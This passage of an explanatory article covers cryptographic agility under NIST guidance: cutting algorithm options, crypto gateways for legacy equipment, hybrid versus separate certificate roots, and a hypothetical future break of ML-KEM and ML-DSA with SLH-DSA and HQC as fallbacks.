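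Flexibility also requires more testing. A product with three methods of key establishment, three signature algorithms and two ciphers has 18 combinations. Removing one method of key establishment leaves 12. NIST therefore advises developers to review which options people use and remove the rest.

Removing an old algorithm doesn't have to make old data unreadable. In one of NIST's examples, an administrator's policy blocks new encryption with the old cipher Triple DES but still permits decryption. The company could apply the same policy to RSA in its backup system, blocking new RSA-protected archives while keeping the old ones readable.

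Some equipment cannot switch to new algorithms. A chip's functions are fixed when it leaves the factory, and small devices often have their algorithms built into the operating system. For old systems that nobody can safely alter, NIST describes a "crypto gateway", a separate device that adds modern encryption to their traffic. A hospital could put one beside a medical scanner. Traffic on the short cable between the two would still have only the old protection, so the gateway should be in the same locked room as the scanner.

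An organization that runs its own certificate authority can either create one hybrid root, which combines an old and a new algorithm, or run two separate roots for a time. NIST points out that a hybrid root may have to be replaced again once the old algorithm is no longer acceptable, and every device has to be set up to trust each new root. With separate roots, the organization can stop issuing certificates under the old one, although its systems have to handle two chains in the meantime. Separate roots look like the better choice for most organizations, because changing a root is the most laborious part of the process.

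### What a second replacement would take

Past transitions have been slow even when they replaced only one algorithm. NIST published AES in 2001 as the successor to Triple DES but did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST plans to phase it out completely by the end of 2030. One reason for the delay was that some systems could not switch in time.

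Suppose that the appointment-software company completes its migration, and that in 2032 someone publishes a practical attack on module lattices. NIST withdraws ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The work ahead depends largely on decisions the company made years earlier:

| System | If the company prepared | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Update OpenSSL, change one line, repeat the tests | Replace the server software first |
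| Staff VPN | Install new firmware and issue new laptop certificates | Buy another appliance |
| Update program | Switch to a second public key that every installed copy already contains | Contact every clinic and install a new copy by hand |
| Archived backups | Decrypt the small AES keys and encrypt them again with the new algorithm | Write a program to do this, after finding out which key protects which file |

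SLH-DSA is already available as a replacement for signatures. The company could add an SLH-DSA public key and the code to check signatures with it to its update program now, and leave both unused. Both have to be in place before an attack becomes practical, because after that the clinics' software could not tell a genuine update containing a new key from a forged one.

Key establishment would take longer. The likely successor, HQC, has no final standard yet, and its messages are several times larger than ML-KEM's, so old firewalls would need testing again. A federal agency would also have to wait for validated modules. In the meantime, new connections would depend on the X25519 half of the hybrid. Re-encrypting the archive's AES keys would not protect copies that an attacker had already taken.

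The company can find out how agile it is before a crisis. NIST expects organizations with mature practices to test them continually, and a small firm could run a test once a year by switching a test copy of its VPN from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024. The IT manager would record how long the change took and add every device that needed separate attention to the inventory.
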